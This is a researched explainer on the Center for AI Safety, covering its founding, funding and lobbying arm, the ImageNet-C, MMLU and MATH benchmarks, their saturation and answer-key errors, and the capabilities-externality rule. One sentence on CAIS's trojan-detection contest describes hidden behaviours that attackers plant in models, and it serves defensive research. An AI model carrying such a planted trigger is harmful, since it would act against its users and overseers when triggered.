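# The Center for AI Safety, from Berkeley benchmark research to advocacy and policy

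## Dan Hendrycks, Berkeley and the founding of the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, pronounced "case") is a San Francisco nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from artificial intelligence. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher then finishing a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, founded it in 2022 with Oliver Zhang. CAIS researches how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, supports researchers elsewhere, and publicly argues for safety standards. It drew worldwide attention in May 2023 with a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Machine-learning researchers already knew Hendrycks for building tests they use to compare their models.

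### Benchmarks

Developers train a machine-learning model by showing it many examples and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit them, rather than by writing its rules by hand. To test whether the model has learned something general or only memorised the examples, they use a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes the procedure in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Researchers split their data into a training set, which they may use however they like, and a test set, on which they rank the finished models.

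In a benchmark, an item is one question with a known answer, such as a photograph of a dog and the name of its breed. A held-out test set is the part of the data that the model does not see in training. The metric turns the model's answers into a number, usually accuracy, which is the share of items it gets right. A baseline is the score of a simple method that a new method should beat. On a four-option multiple-choice test, the floor is about 25%, the score from blind guessing, and the ceiling is 100%. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. By then, mistakes in the answer key may matter as much as differences between the models.

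Benchmarks let two groups who have never met compare their work easily, and they give researchers credit for small improvements. They also encourage competition. For most of the 2010s, companies competed on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and Hardt counts more than 15,000 papers with results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Benchmarking studies tied to language models rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, according to *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Safety researchers also adopted benchmarks, which *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes as the most common response to the risks of AI.

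Thomas Woodside, the first employee of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), helped draft its guide to designing benchmarks, *Devising ML Metrics*, in 2022. *Devising ML Metrics* starts from the premise that metrics drive machine learning, so anyone who wants researchers to take up a neglected problem must first give them a way to measure progress on it. It says a benchmark should report one headline number, because people will not remember eight, and should include a simple baseline and a better method, to prove that progress is possible. Scores should start low, since researchers who see 90% will assume there is little left to do.

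The guide also asks for at least a few thousand test items, so that a one-point improvement is detectable. The arithmetic behind that is short. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n independent items, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that gets half the items right, this comes to 5 percentage points with 100 items and 1 point with 2,500. With the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a benchmark that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, it is about 0.4 points. (Comparing two models on the same items usually does a little better than this, because both face the same hard questions.)

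Hardt concedes nearly all of the many complaints about benchmarks, including that developers tune their models to the test, models exploit accidents in the data, and scores often fail to carry over to real tasks. His defence is limited to the finding that, in the ImageNet period, the ranking of models held up well from one dataset to another, even though the accuracy figures did not. This is less reassuring for language models because developers train them on huge crawls of the web, so one model may have seen material close to the test and another may not. On benchmarks that average over many different tasks, adding a few poor models to the comparison can also reorder the leaders. A high score on such a benchmark is evidence of ability, but a small lead over a rival is much less informative than it looks.

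### From Missouri to Berkeley

Hendrycks grew up in an evangelical Christian household in Marshfield, Missouri, and took his bachelor's degree at the University of Chicago in 2018. He had by then already left a mark on the field. In 2016 he and Kevin Gimpel proposed the Gaussian Error Linear Unit, or GELU, an activation function. Activation functions are the small non-linear operations inside a neural network; without them, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. A common choice at the time, the ReLU, passes positive inputs through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. GELU replaces the sharp corner with a curve:

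GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x. GELU turns an input of 1 into about 0.84 and an input of −1 into about −0.16, where the ReLU would give 1 and 0. In a short biography for the talk *ML Safety*, Hendrycks lists BERT, GPT and Vision Transformers among the models that use GELU. It is a general improvement to neural networks and has no particular connection with safety.

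Hendrycks began his doctorate at Berkeley in 2018 under Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt. He has named *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on machines that surpass human intelligence, as one of the influences that led him to AI safety. Much of his work at Berkeley consisted of datasets, including ImageNet-C for image classifiers and MMLU and MATH for language models. In September 2021, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) set out an agenda for other researchers. It described four problems as ready for research: making models withstand hazards, detecting hazards, steering what models do, and reducing dangers in the setting where people deploy them. One co-author worked at Google and another at OpenAI, so the agenda had support in industry from the start.

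Hendrycks's thesis, *Machine Learning Safety* (2022), collects seven papers on reliability, meaning how well models handle unusual or hostile inputs, and two on alignment, meaning how to steer models towards human values. It ends with a version of the 2021 roadmap but does not include MMLU or MATH, which later became famous.

In the introduction, Hendrycks recalls an episode from 2016 that shows how he worked. A model trained to recognise a fixed set of objects will give one of its usual answers even for a picture of something else, and a safe system should detect that the input is unfamiliar. Few people were studying this problem with deep learning, and their methods did barely better than chance. Hendrycks and Gimpel had no collection of anomalies to test on, so they reused existing classification datasets, training a model on one kind of data and then showing it another. They found that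 the classifier's confidence, which tends to drop on unfamiliar inputs, was a better signal than the more elaborate methods. The detector was very simple, and the larger contribution was a test that others could run and a score to beat, which is close to what *Devising ML Metrics* would recommend six years later.

### The organisation

Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, a profile drawn from tax filings, dates the start of CAIS to April 2022, the same spring as the thesis. By the end of that year, CAIS had five employees, had taken in $6.7 million and had spent about $820,000. Its largest listed donor was the foundation Good Ventures.

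The Center for AI Safety says its mission is to reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI through research, field-building and advocacy. Its technical research develops benchmarks and methods for making models safer, while its conceptual research covers ethics, strategy and how AI might cause a catastrophe.

In its first year, CAIS worked mainly on field-building, which means increasing the number of people and tools available for safety research. It held a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, which drew over 140 papers. It ran a contest in detecting trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model, and 70 teams submitted more than 1,200 entries. It also started a fellowship for philosophers. Later projects include a textbook, online courses and SafeBench, which the Center for AI Safety's *Work overview* lists under field-building. SafeBench is a competition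 with $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks, the kind of work Hendrycks had done as a student.

CAIS's advocacy, which covers public statements and policy work, has grown since the early years, as has the organisation. In June 2026 CAIS appointed Devin Kim as president and set up the Frontier Security Institute in Washington to connect AI developers with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress (Center for AI Safety, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President*, 2026). Kim came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which Hendrycks has advised for a dollar a year, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*. Hendrycks remains executive director.

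### A charity and its lobbying arm

US tax law limits CAIS's political activity because CAIS is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. It pays no income tax on its charitable work, and donors can deduct their gifts. In exchange, it cannot take part in election campaigns, and lobbying can be "no substantial part" of its activities. Congress added the lobbying limit in 1934. Chung (2024) found little record of the reasons in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a Congressional Research Service report, though legislators seem to have disliked the idea of deductible gifts paying for lobbying.

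What counts as substantial depends on which of two tests applies. By default the Internal Revenue Service, or IRS, looks at all the circumstances, including staff time, volunteer time and money, and there is no fixed threshold. A charity that goes too far can lose its exemption. Most charities can instead choose a test based on spending alone, with the limits set out in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. They may then spend on lobbying:

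- 20% of the first $500,000 of their spending on charitable purposes
- 15% of the next $500,000
- 10% of the next $500,000
- 5% of the rest, up to a total allowance of $1 million a year

Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, another nonprofit database, gives CAIS an operating budget of $7.2 million for 2024. If all of that qualified, the formula would allow $510,000, made up of $225,000 on the first $1.5 million and $285,000 on the remaining $5.7 million. Only a quarter of that could go to "grassroots" lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators. A charity that overspends pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that regularly overspends by a wide margin loses its exemption.

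Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation at any level of government, which is narrower than its everyday meaning. As Chung explains, a charity can generally publish nonpartisan research, discuss broad social issues without going into specific bills, and testify when a legislature officially asks it to. A charity can therefore do much of what most people would call advocacy, such as publicly warning about a danger. Backing a particular bill counts against the limit, and giving money to another group that lobbies may count too.

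A "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4) has no such limit, and the IRS accepts lobbying as its sole activity if the legislation bears on its purpose. However, donors generally cannot deduct their gifts as charitable contributions. Advocates for many American causes therefore run one organisation of each type. Setting up the 501(c)(4) early is safer, because a charity that loses its status through excessive lobbying cannot then convert to one.

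CAIS lobbies in Congress and the states through a second organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The fund was legally formed in July 2023, according to its first tax return, which Intellispect's *Center For Ai Safety Action Fund Inc* reproduces in part. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024), a newsletter reviewing the year, instead dates the launch to 2024 and mentions a formal event in Washington that July.

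The Action Fund began small, raising $718,870, spending $139,139 and employing two people in 2023. It is formally independent of CAIS, with separate money and different permitted activities, but the two overlap heavily. Hendrycks was its unpaid president, working five hours a week, and Bri Treece, the chief operating officer of CAIS, was its secretary. Both organisations gave the same floor of the same San Francisco building as their address.

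### Timeline

Several of the nine cases below overlap in time. In the most recent, from November 2026, Hendrycks called for a pause in training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

| Date | Case |
|---|---|
| 2019–2021 | ImageNet-C, MMLU and MATH, the Berkeley benchmarks |
| 2021–2024 | The effort to separate safety research from work that makes models more capable |
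| From 2023 | A computing cluster for academic safety researchers |
| May 2023 | The extinction statement |
| 2024 | WMDP and HarmBench, tests of dangerous knowledge and of resistance to misuse |
| February–September 2024 | SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models |
| 2024 | Gray Swan, an AI security company, and the criticism of mixing research with advocacy |
| September 2024–January 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions |
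| March 2025–November 2026 | From the paper "Superintelligence Strategy" to the call for a pause |

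## ImageNet-C, MMLU and MATH, the Berkeley benchmarks

Three datasets from Hendrycks's time at Berkeley became standard tests in machine learning. ImageNet-C (2019) measures how accurately image classifiers label degraded pictures. MMLU (2020) and MATH (2021) test language models, MMLU on subjects from high-school geography to professional law and MATH on competition mathematics. ImageNet-C is clearly relevant to safety, because a classifier that fails in fog is dangerous in a car. MMLU and MATH measure general competence and became much better known.

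### ImageNet-C

A classifier is robust if it keeps its accuracy when pictures differ from the ones it learned from. In the late 2010s, most research on robustness dealt with adversarial examples, pictures that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a particular model. Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, instead studied ordinary damage such as camera noise, motion blur and snow in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). Adversarial robustness is a model's accuracy under the most harmful small change, while corruption robustness is its average accuracy across common kinds of damage that nobody designed to fool it.

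ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs. Three are kinds of noise, four are blurs, four imitate weather or light (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four are digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each comes at five levels of severity, which makes 75 degraded versions of each photograph. The original labels still apply because the corruptions don't change what object a photograph shows.

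Models are supposed to be trained on clean images and see the corruptions only during testing. Earlier experiments had found that training on one type of blur did not generalize to other blurs, so a model trained on the test's own corruptions would look more robust than it is. Hendrycks and Dietterich provide four extra corruptions, including speckle noise and spatter, for researchers who need data for tuning.

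Simply counting errors would not be a fair way to score the test, because fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. For a classifier f and a corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s)

Here E(f, c, s) is the share of pictures that f gets wrong at severity s, and the sums run over the five severities. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

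A model can improve its mCE just by getting better at clean pictures. The relative corruption error is meant to remove that effect, by counting only the errors that the corruption adds:

Relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, c, s) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, c, s) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

On pictures with Gaussian noise, the grain in low-light photographs, AlexNet gets 88.6% wrong, averaged over the five severities. ResNet-50, a popular network from 2015, has a corruption error of 80%, so it gets about 0.80 × 88.6 = 70.9% wrong, a clear improvement. On clean pictures, AlexNet's error is 43.5% and ResNet-50's is 23.9%. Noise therefore adds 45.1 points to AlexNet's error and 47.0 points to ResNet-50's. ResNet-50's relative corruption error is 47.0 / 45.1, or about 104%, so by this measure it is slightly less robust than AlexNet, which is three years older.

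The averages over all 15 corruptions show much the same thing:

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE (%) | Relative mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, clean error nearly halved and mCE fell by almost a quarter, but relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed, and that the newer networks did better on corrupted pictures mostly because they did better on all pictures. However, the two largest networks in the table also clearly beat AlexNet on relative mCE, and the paper recommends such networks for improving robustness.

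The finding also depends on subtracting errors rather than comparing proportions. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet got 11.4% of pictures right, a fifth of its clean accuracy, while ResNet-50 got 29.1% right, or 38% of its clean accuracy. AlexNet had less accuracy to lose, so a measure based on the size of the drop makes it look more robust. ResNet-50 was still hardly robust, getting about 61% of pictures wrong across all 15 corruptions.

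Briefly retraining ResNet-50 on pictures with evened-out contrast lowered its mCE from 76.7% to 74.5%, and adding training pictures repainted in other artistic styles lowered it to 69.3%. Cleaning up the pictures with a standard noise filter raised mCE to 82.1%, probably because the filter also blurred fine detail in pictures that had no noise, an effect that would not show up in a benchmark of only noisy pictures.

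*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) develops the objection that, even with 15 corruptions, the result depends on which ones the benchmark includes. Two corruptions overlap if the models that handle one well also tend to handle the other well, and a benchmark with many overlapping corruptions counts the same skill several times. ImageNet-C has this problem to some extent. In the original results, each network's corruption errors on the three kinds of noise are within about six points of one another.

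*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018) paired ImageNet-C with Icons-50, which tests whether classifiers recognise known objects in new styles. The 2019 version replaced Icons-50 with ImageNet-P, a set of short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame. When a sequence gradually rescaled the picture, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its prediction between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time. In 2019, Hendrycks and others also released ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong.

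### MMLU

By 2020 language benchmarks were quickly becoming too easy. Models beat the human score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, within a year, and reached roughly human level on its harder replacement, SuperGLUE, about as fast. Many newer tests covered common sense that almost any child has. Developers were training models on Wikipedia, thousands of books and much of the web, but nobody had measured how much specialised knowledge the models had picked up. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) set out to do so in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*.

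Their benchmark, MMLU, covers 57 subjects in the sciences, the humanities, the social sciences and fields such as medicine and accounting. Graduate and undergraduate students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions by hand from free sources online. Many are practice questions for real exams, including the Graduate Record Examination and the US Medical Licensing Examination. Others come from university courses or from material for readers of Oxford University Press books. Every subject has at least 100 test questions. (The paper puts the whole test set at 14,079 questions, slightly more than the 14,042 in the released files.)

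MMLU has almost no training data, whereas most earlier benchmarks let a model practise on a large bank of similar questions. It allows at most five worked examples per subject, which go into the prompt before the question. The reasoning was that people learn law mainly from books and lectures, and that a model should likewise have learned it in its general training. The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D, and the most probable letter counts as its answer, so grading takes no human judgement.

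The full version of GPT-3, OpenAI's newest language model at the time, had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and scored 43.9%. Its three smaller versions, with up to 13 billion parameters, all scored about 25%, no better than guessing. The paper's highest score was 48.9%, from UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model that its developers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on other question-answering datasets.

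Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site, scored 34.5% on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%. Where results from the original exam were available, they used the 95th-percentile score, which is around 87% on the medical licensing exam. For the other subjects they made an educated guess. The estimate is for specialists each answering questions in their own field, so a model that scores 90% has done better than any individual is likely to do.

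GPT-3's accuracy varied widely by subject, from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. It did worse on elementary mathematics (29.9%) than on college mathematics (35.0%). With as few as 100 questions in a subject, a gap of five points could easily be due to chance, but other evidence suggests that calculation was a real weakness. Nine of GPT-3's ten worst subjects were scientific or mathematical ones that rely on calculation. It could state the rule for the order of operations and then give (1 + 1) × 2 as 3. Its confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy, with the averages differing by up to 24 percentage points in some subjects.

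Hendrycks and colleagues were most worried about law and morality, where GPT-3 was close to chance. MMLU's questions on moral scenarios come from ETHICS, a dataset that Hendrycks and others had released earlier in 2020 to test whether models can predict widely shared moral judgements about everyday situations. They argued that models must do well on such questions to be aligned with human values. This connects MMLU to safety, but only loosely, because a model that predicts moral judgements correctly may still act against them, and most of the 57 subjects have nothing to do with morality.

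The paper leaves open whether larger models would solve the test. By estimates at the time, a model ten times larger needed about five times as much data, and little text exists about obscure subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a small model on 1.6 million summaries of court cases to improve its legal knowledge, but it still scored only 36.1% on professional law.

Other researchers soon took up MMLU. *UL2* (2022) reports MMLU scores of 39.2% for a 20-billion-parameter language model and 27.5% for a version of T5-XXL, then an established model. Versions in other languages followed, such as *TurkishMMLU* (2024). According to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), MMLU was the dominant general benchmark for language models through 2023.

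### MATH

MATH came out in March 2021 and was much harder for the models of the day. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, gathered 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems span seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and each has a difficulty rating from 1 to 5 and a full written solution. One of them asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red one, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones. (The answer is seven: two yellows, or one of six pairs of different colours.)

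Earlier mathematics datasets mostly contained either formal proofs, which need special software to check, or routine calculations, which large models could already do. MATH problems usually take some insight to solve, but a short program can still grade them. The model writes its final answer inside a box command in LaTeX, the typesetting language that mathematicians use. The program extracts that answer, allows for differences in format (0.5 and 1/2 count as the same) and checks for an exact match with the reference answer.

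Exact matching is objective and takes little effort, and guessing rarely works because the answers are not multiple-choice. Its weakness is that it checks only the final answer. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, reaches the right answer, 8, through a string of false inequalities.

When MATH was released, the models tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. GPT-3 scored 5.2% with only examples in its prompt. The best result came from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 that had first trained on a large collection of easier exercises assembled by Hendrycks and colleagues. Six university students also spent an hour each on 20 of the problems, doing the arithmetic by hand. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. The students' scores are rough guides because, with only 20 problems, the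 first student's 40% has a standard error of about 11 points.

Making the models larger helped very little. When GPT-2 grew from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters, its accuracy rose from 5.4% to 6.9%, or roughly 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. The paper estimated that at that rate, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. GPT-3 had about 10¹¹. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that bigger models would not be enough and that progress on MATH would probably need new algorithms.

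The extrapolation is fragile because it extends a gain of 1.5 points across 26 orders of magnitude, starting from models that got almost every problem wrong. The paper also hints at what would change. When Hendrycks and colleagues had GPT-2 write out a solution before answering, its accuracy fell to 5.3%, apparently because one early mistake derailed the rest. They suggested that writing out the steps could start to help once models made fewer such mistakes.

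### How quickly the scores rose

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, one of Hendrycks's supervisors and a co-author of MMLU and MATH, set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. For 2022 they expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores, which Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, were 50.3% and about 68%, both far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions.

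The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and extra training on mathematical text, and was published on the day the forecasts came due. Minerva wrote out its reasoning and took the most common answer from many attempts. In one sense this supported the 2021 paper, since size alone had not produced the result. But the extra methods arrived within 15 months and were fairly simple.

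Very few people had expected this. Steinhardt had been surprised when the forecasters predicted just over 50% on MATH by 2025, and at least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. The contest's software limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but not the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a separate team with a good record, for a forecast without such limits, and 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of its prediction for 2026. He writes in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

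Progress was slower than forecast on only one of the four benchmarks, a test of robustness to adversarial images. One year and one robustness test are limited evidence, but a safety researcher would rather have seen robustness improve faster than forecast and the other benchmarks lag.

Models were close to the maximum score on MATH by the end of 2024. Barnett (2021) had asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, with a deadline of January 2025. The best score was 94.8%, higher than the Olympiad medallist's score on the sample of 20 problems.

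### Errors in MMLU's answer key

As scores on MMLU approached 90%, mistakes in the answer key started to matter. For the main audit, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts recheck 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects. More than 9% of these 5,700 questions were faulty. After adjusting for the subjects' different sizes, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty.

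The experts checked whether each question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key marked that option. Virology was the worst subject, with 57% of its questions faulty. In about a third of the virology questions, the key marked the wrong option. For example, it marked as correct the option of sending the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. More than 20% of the questions on college chemistry and on logical fallacies were also faulty.

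Many of these errors seem to come from copying the questions. When a college chemistry question ran over several lines in the original, part of it sometimes became option A, and the real option D disappeared. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that readers cannot see. Some law and accounting questions assume American rules without stating this.

Gema and colleagues also argue that the errors distort the ranking of models, but their evidence for this is weaker. On virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rises from 16th place to first when only sound questions count. But the sample had only 43 sound questions, and the ten models compared scored between 86% and 93% on them, a range of about three questions. Some of the other changes are too large for faulty questions to explain. GPT-4's score on human sexuality drops from 91% to 43%, but a model that gets 9% of all the questions wrong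 could get most of the sound ones wrong only if hardly any were sound. The 91% comes from HELM, an outside leaderboard, so the drop is more likely due to a difference in how GPT-4's answers were read in the two tests.

More worryingly, they also found that on professional law and formal logic, some models agreed with the key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. A model that gives the same wrong answer as the key may well have been trained on the key, so MMLU's questions were probably in the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues had checked GPT-3 in 2020 and found no signs of memorisation, but developers trained later models on newer web text, after MMLU was online.

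Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, gives rates of invalid questions ranging from 2% for MMLU's mathematics to 31% for a group of five MMLU subjects, based on 2025 work by Truong and colleagues. These rates are not directly comparable with the 6.49%, because Truong and colleagues used statistics to pick out suspicious questions for experts to review. The chart's label, "Precision@50", suggests that the rates apply to the 50 most suspicious questions in each set.

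If the 6.49% error rate is about right, MMLU's practical ceiling is near 95%, the score a model would get by answering every sound question correctly and matching the key on a quarter of the faulty ones. Among models scoring above 90%, a lead of a point or two could therefore come from the faulty questions alone.

### Saturation

MMLU stopped separating the best models in about 2024. Stanford HAI gives the example of GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, two OpenAI models that were about 1 point apart on MMLU. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version from 2024 with ten options per question, they were 9 points apart. MATH had also stopped separating the best models by the end of that year.

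Saturation can also be measured. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score on a benchmark and divide it by the standard error of that gap. Calling the result R, they define a saturation index:

S = exp(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart, and near 0 when the gaps are clear. Low scores can also be close together, so Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if the scores are also near the highest level that seems attainable. To calculate the standard error, they replace the number of questions with its square root so that very large tests don't dominate the results.

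That last choice matters a lot for MMLU-Pro. In early 2026 its best score was 91.2% and its fifth-best was 88.6%, on about 12,000 questions. Using the square root of 12,000, about 110, in the formula gives a standard error of 4.1 points, an R of 0.63 and an index of 0.67, at the upper end of what Akhtar and colleagues call moderate. With all 12,000 questions, the standard error would be 0.4 points and the index practically zero. The leading models therefore differ measurably on MMLU-Pro, but the differences are small. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has dropped MMLU-Pro and two other benchmarks from its rankings, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

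By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied had high or very high saturation. Older tests and tests with fewer questions tended to be more saturated, though the trend with age was modest. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, which is too few to settle the matter. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and MATH, which is not, fit that finding because they became saturated at about the same time.

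By 2026 the leading developers had largely stopped using MMLU and MATH. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out without a score on either test, although Indian models show their strongest results on them. A missing score does not prove saturation, since a developer may also leave one out because of cost or marketing. Mathematics tests have moved up to Olympiad problems. *MathNet* (2026) collects 30,676 of them from 47 countries, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro already solved 78.4% when the benchmark came out in April. For general knowledge, Hendrycks later built Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder successor to MMLU.

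### The recipe

ImageNet-C, MMLU and MATH are built in much the same way, and parts of the benchmark design guide that CAIS drafted in 2022 read like a description of them.

| | ImageNet-C | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected ability | Coping with ordinary damage to pictures | Specialist knowledge across many fields | Solving problems that need insight |
| Best result at release | mCE of 62.2% (AlexNet = 100%) | 48.9% (chance = 25%) | 6.9% |
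| Headline number | mCE | Average accuracy | Accuracy |
| Automatic grading | Compare the label | Compare the letter | Compare the boxed answer |
| Raw material | ImageNet photographs | Practice exams and course questions | Competition problems |

Each benchmark measured an ability that existing tests had neglected and showed that the best models were still bad at it. Each also gave other researchers free data, automatic grading and a single score to improve.

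The material already existed, usually with answers, so a few students could assemble a test that would have been expensive to write from scratch. Hendrycks had also reused existing material in 2016 for his test of unfamiliar inputs. But questions copied from the web can contain mistakes or acquire them in copying, as MMLU's did. Some questions were probably already in the models' training data, and publishing the full test makes that more likely for every later model.

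The recipe also works for abilities that have little to do with safety. It produced ImageNet-C for safety researchers, as well as MMLU and MATH, which every AI company could use as convenient targets for general competence. Hendrycks soon took up the question of whether such targets speed up the development of more capable models.

### From the author lists to CAIS

Three of Hendrycks's collaborators on these datasets, Steven Basart, Mantas Mazeika and Andy Zou, later published research as members of CAIS. Basart co-wrote the ImageNet-A, ETHICS, MMLU and MATH papers, and Mazeika and Zou co-wrote the MMLU paper. Only Zou was at Berkeley when MMLU came out, while Basart was at the University of Chicago and Mazeika at the University of Illinois. Basart and Mazeika had been involved from early on, and the ImageNet-C paper thanks both for their suggestions.

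Some of the funding also came from organisations concerned with the long-term risks of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gave a grant for ImageNet-C. Hendrycks held a fellowship from Open Philanthropy when he worked on MMLU. Open Philanthropy's main funder, the foundation Good Ventures, became CAIS's largest listed donor in its first year.

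## Separating safety research from capabilities research

Work that makes an AI model more reliable often also makes it more useful, so it can be hard to tell whether a result made AI safer or just more capable. Since 2022 Hendrycks has argued that safety research should improve safety more than ordinary progress in AI would have anyway. CAIS adopted a version of this rule, and in 2024 its researchers tried to turn it into a measurement.

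### Four problems

The 2021 agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, does not yet state the rule. Hendrycks and colleagues define safety research as work that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare but severe ones. They concentrate on problems that greater capabilities would make worse, or that looked likely to get harder during the 2020s, and sort them under four headings:

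- **Robustness** means coping with rare events and with attackers. A self-driving car has to recognise a tilted stop sign and ignore one printed on a shirt.
- **Monitoring** means spotting hazards, for example by flagging unusual inputs, checking whether a model's stated confidence is accurate, and looking for abilities that its designers did not intend.
- **Alignment** means giving models objectives that reflect human values. Easily measured substitutes, such as clicks or watch time, can work against what people actually want.
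- **Systemic safety** means using machine learning to protect the setting in which AI operates, such as by detecting cyberattacks or improving the forecasts that political leaders rely on.

An earlier agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and others, focused more on robustness and alignment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the 2021 headings as a wider view of safety because they add monitoring and systemic effects.

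### A test for side effects

The rule comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. The paper's starting point is that intelligence can help or harm safety. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goal. So when safety work also raises general capabilities, a side effect the paper calls a capabilities externality, its overall effect on safety is unclear.

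Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that researchers first measure how much a new method improves a safety metric, such as the detection of unfamiliar images, and then how it affects a measure of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet. Suppose that, among existing classifiers, each extra point of accuracy tends to bring an extra point of detection. A method that adds four points to both leaves the balance between safety and capabilities unchanged, while one that adds four points of detection and no accuracy improves it. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to improve this balance, and suggest that the more cautious avoid raising capabilities at all.

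By this standard, they were sceptical of two popular kinds of safety research. Training a language model on people's preferences tends to make it more intelligent in general, because people prefer smarter models. Making a model more truthful can mean making it more accurate, which every developer wants anyway. They advised researchers interested in truthfulness to work on honesty and on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

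The paper also includes a questionnaire for authors, with worked examples. One covers Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games that Hendrycks, Mazeika and others had annotated to show which actions are immoral. The example lists one small contribution to capabilities as a possible harm, because the team had modified a popular software library to make GPT-2 generate text faster.

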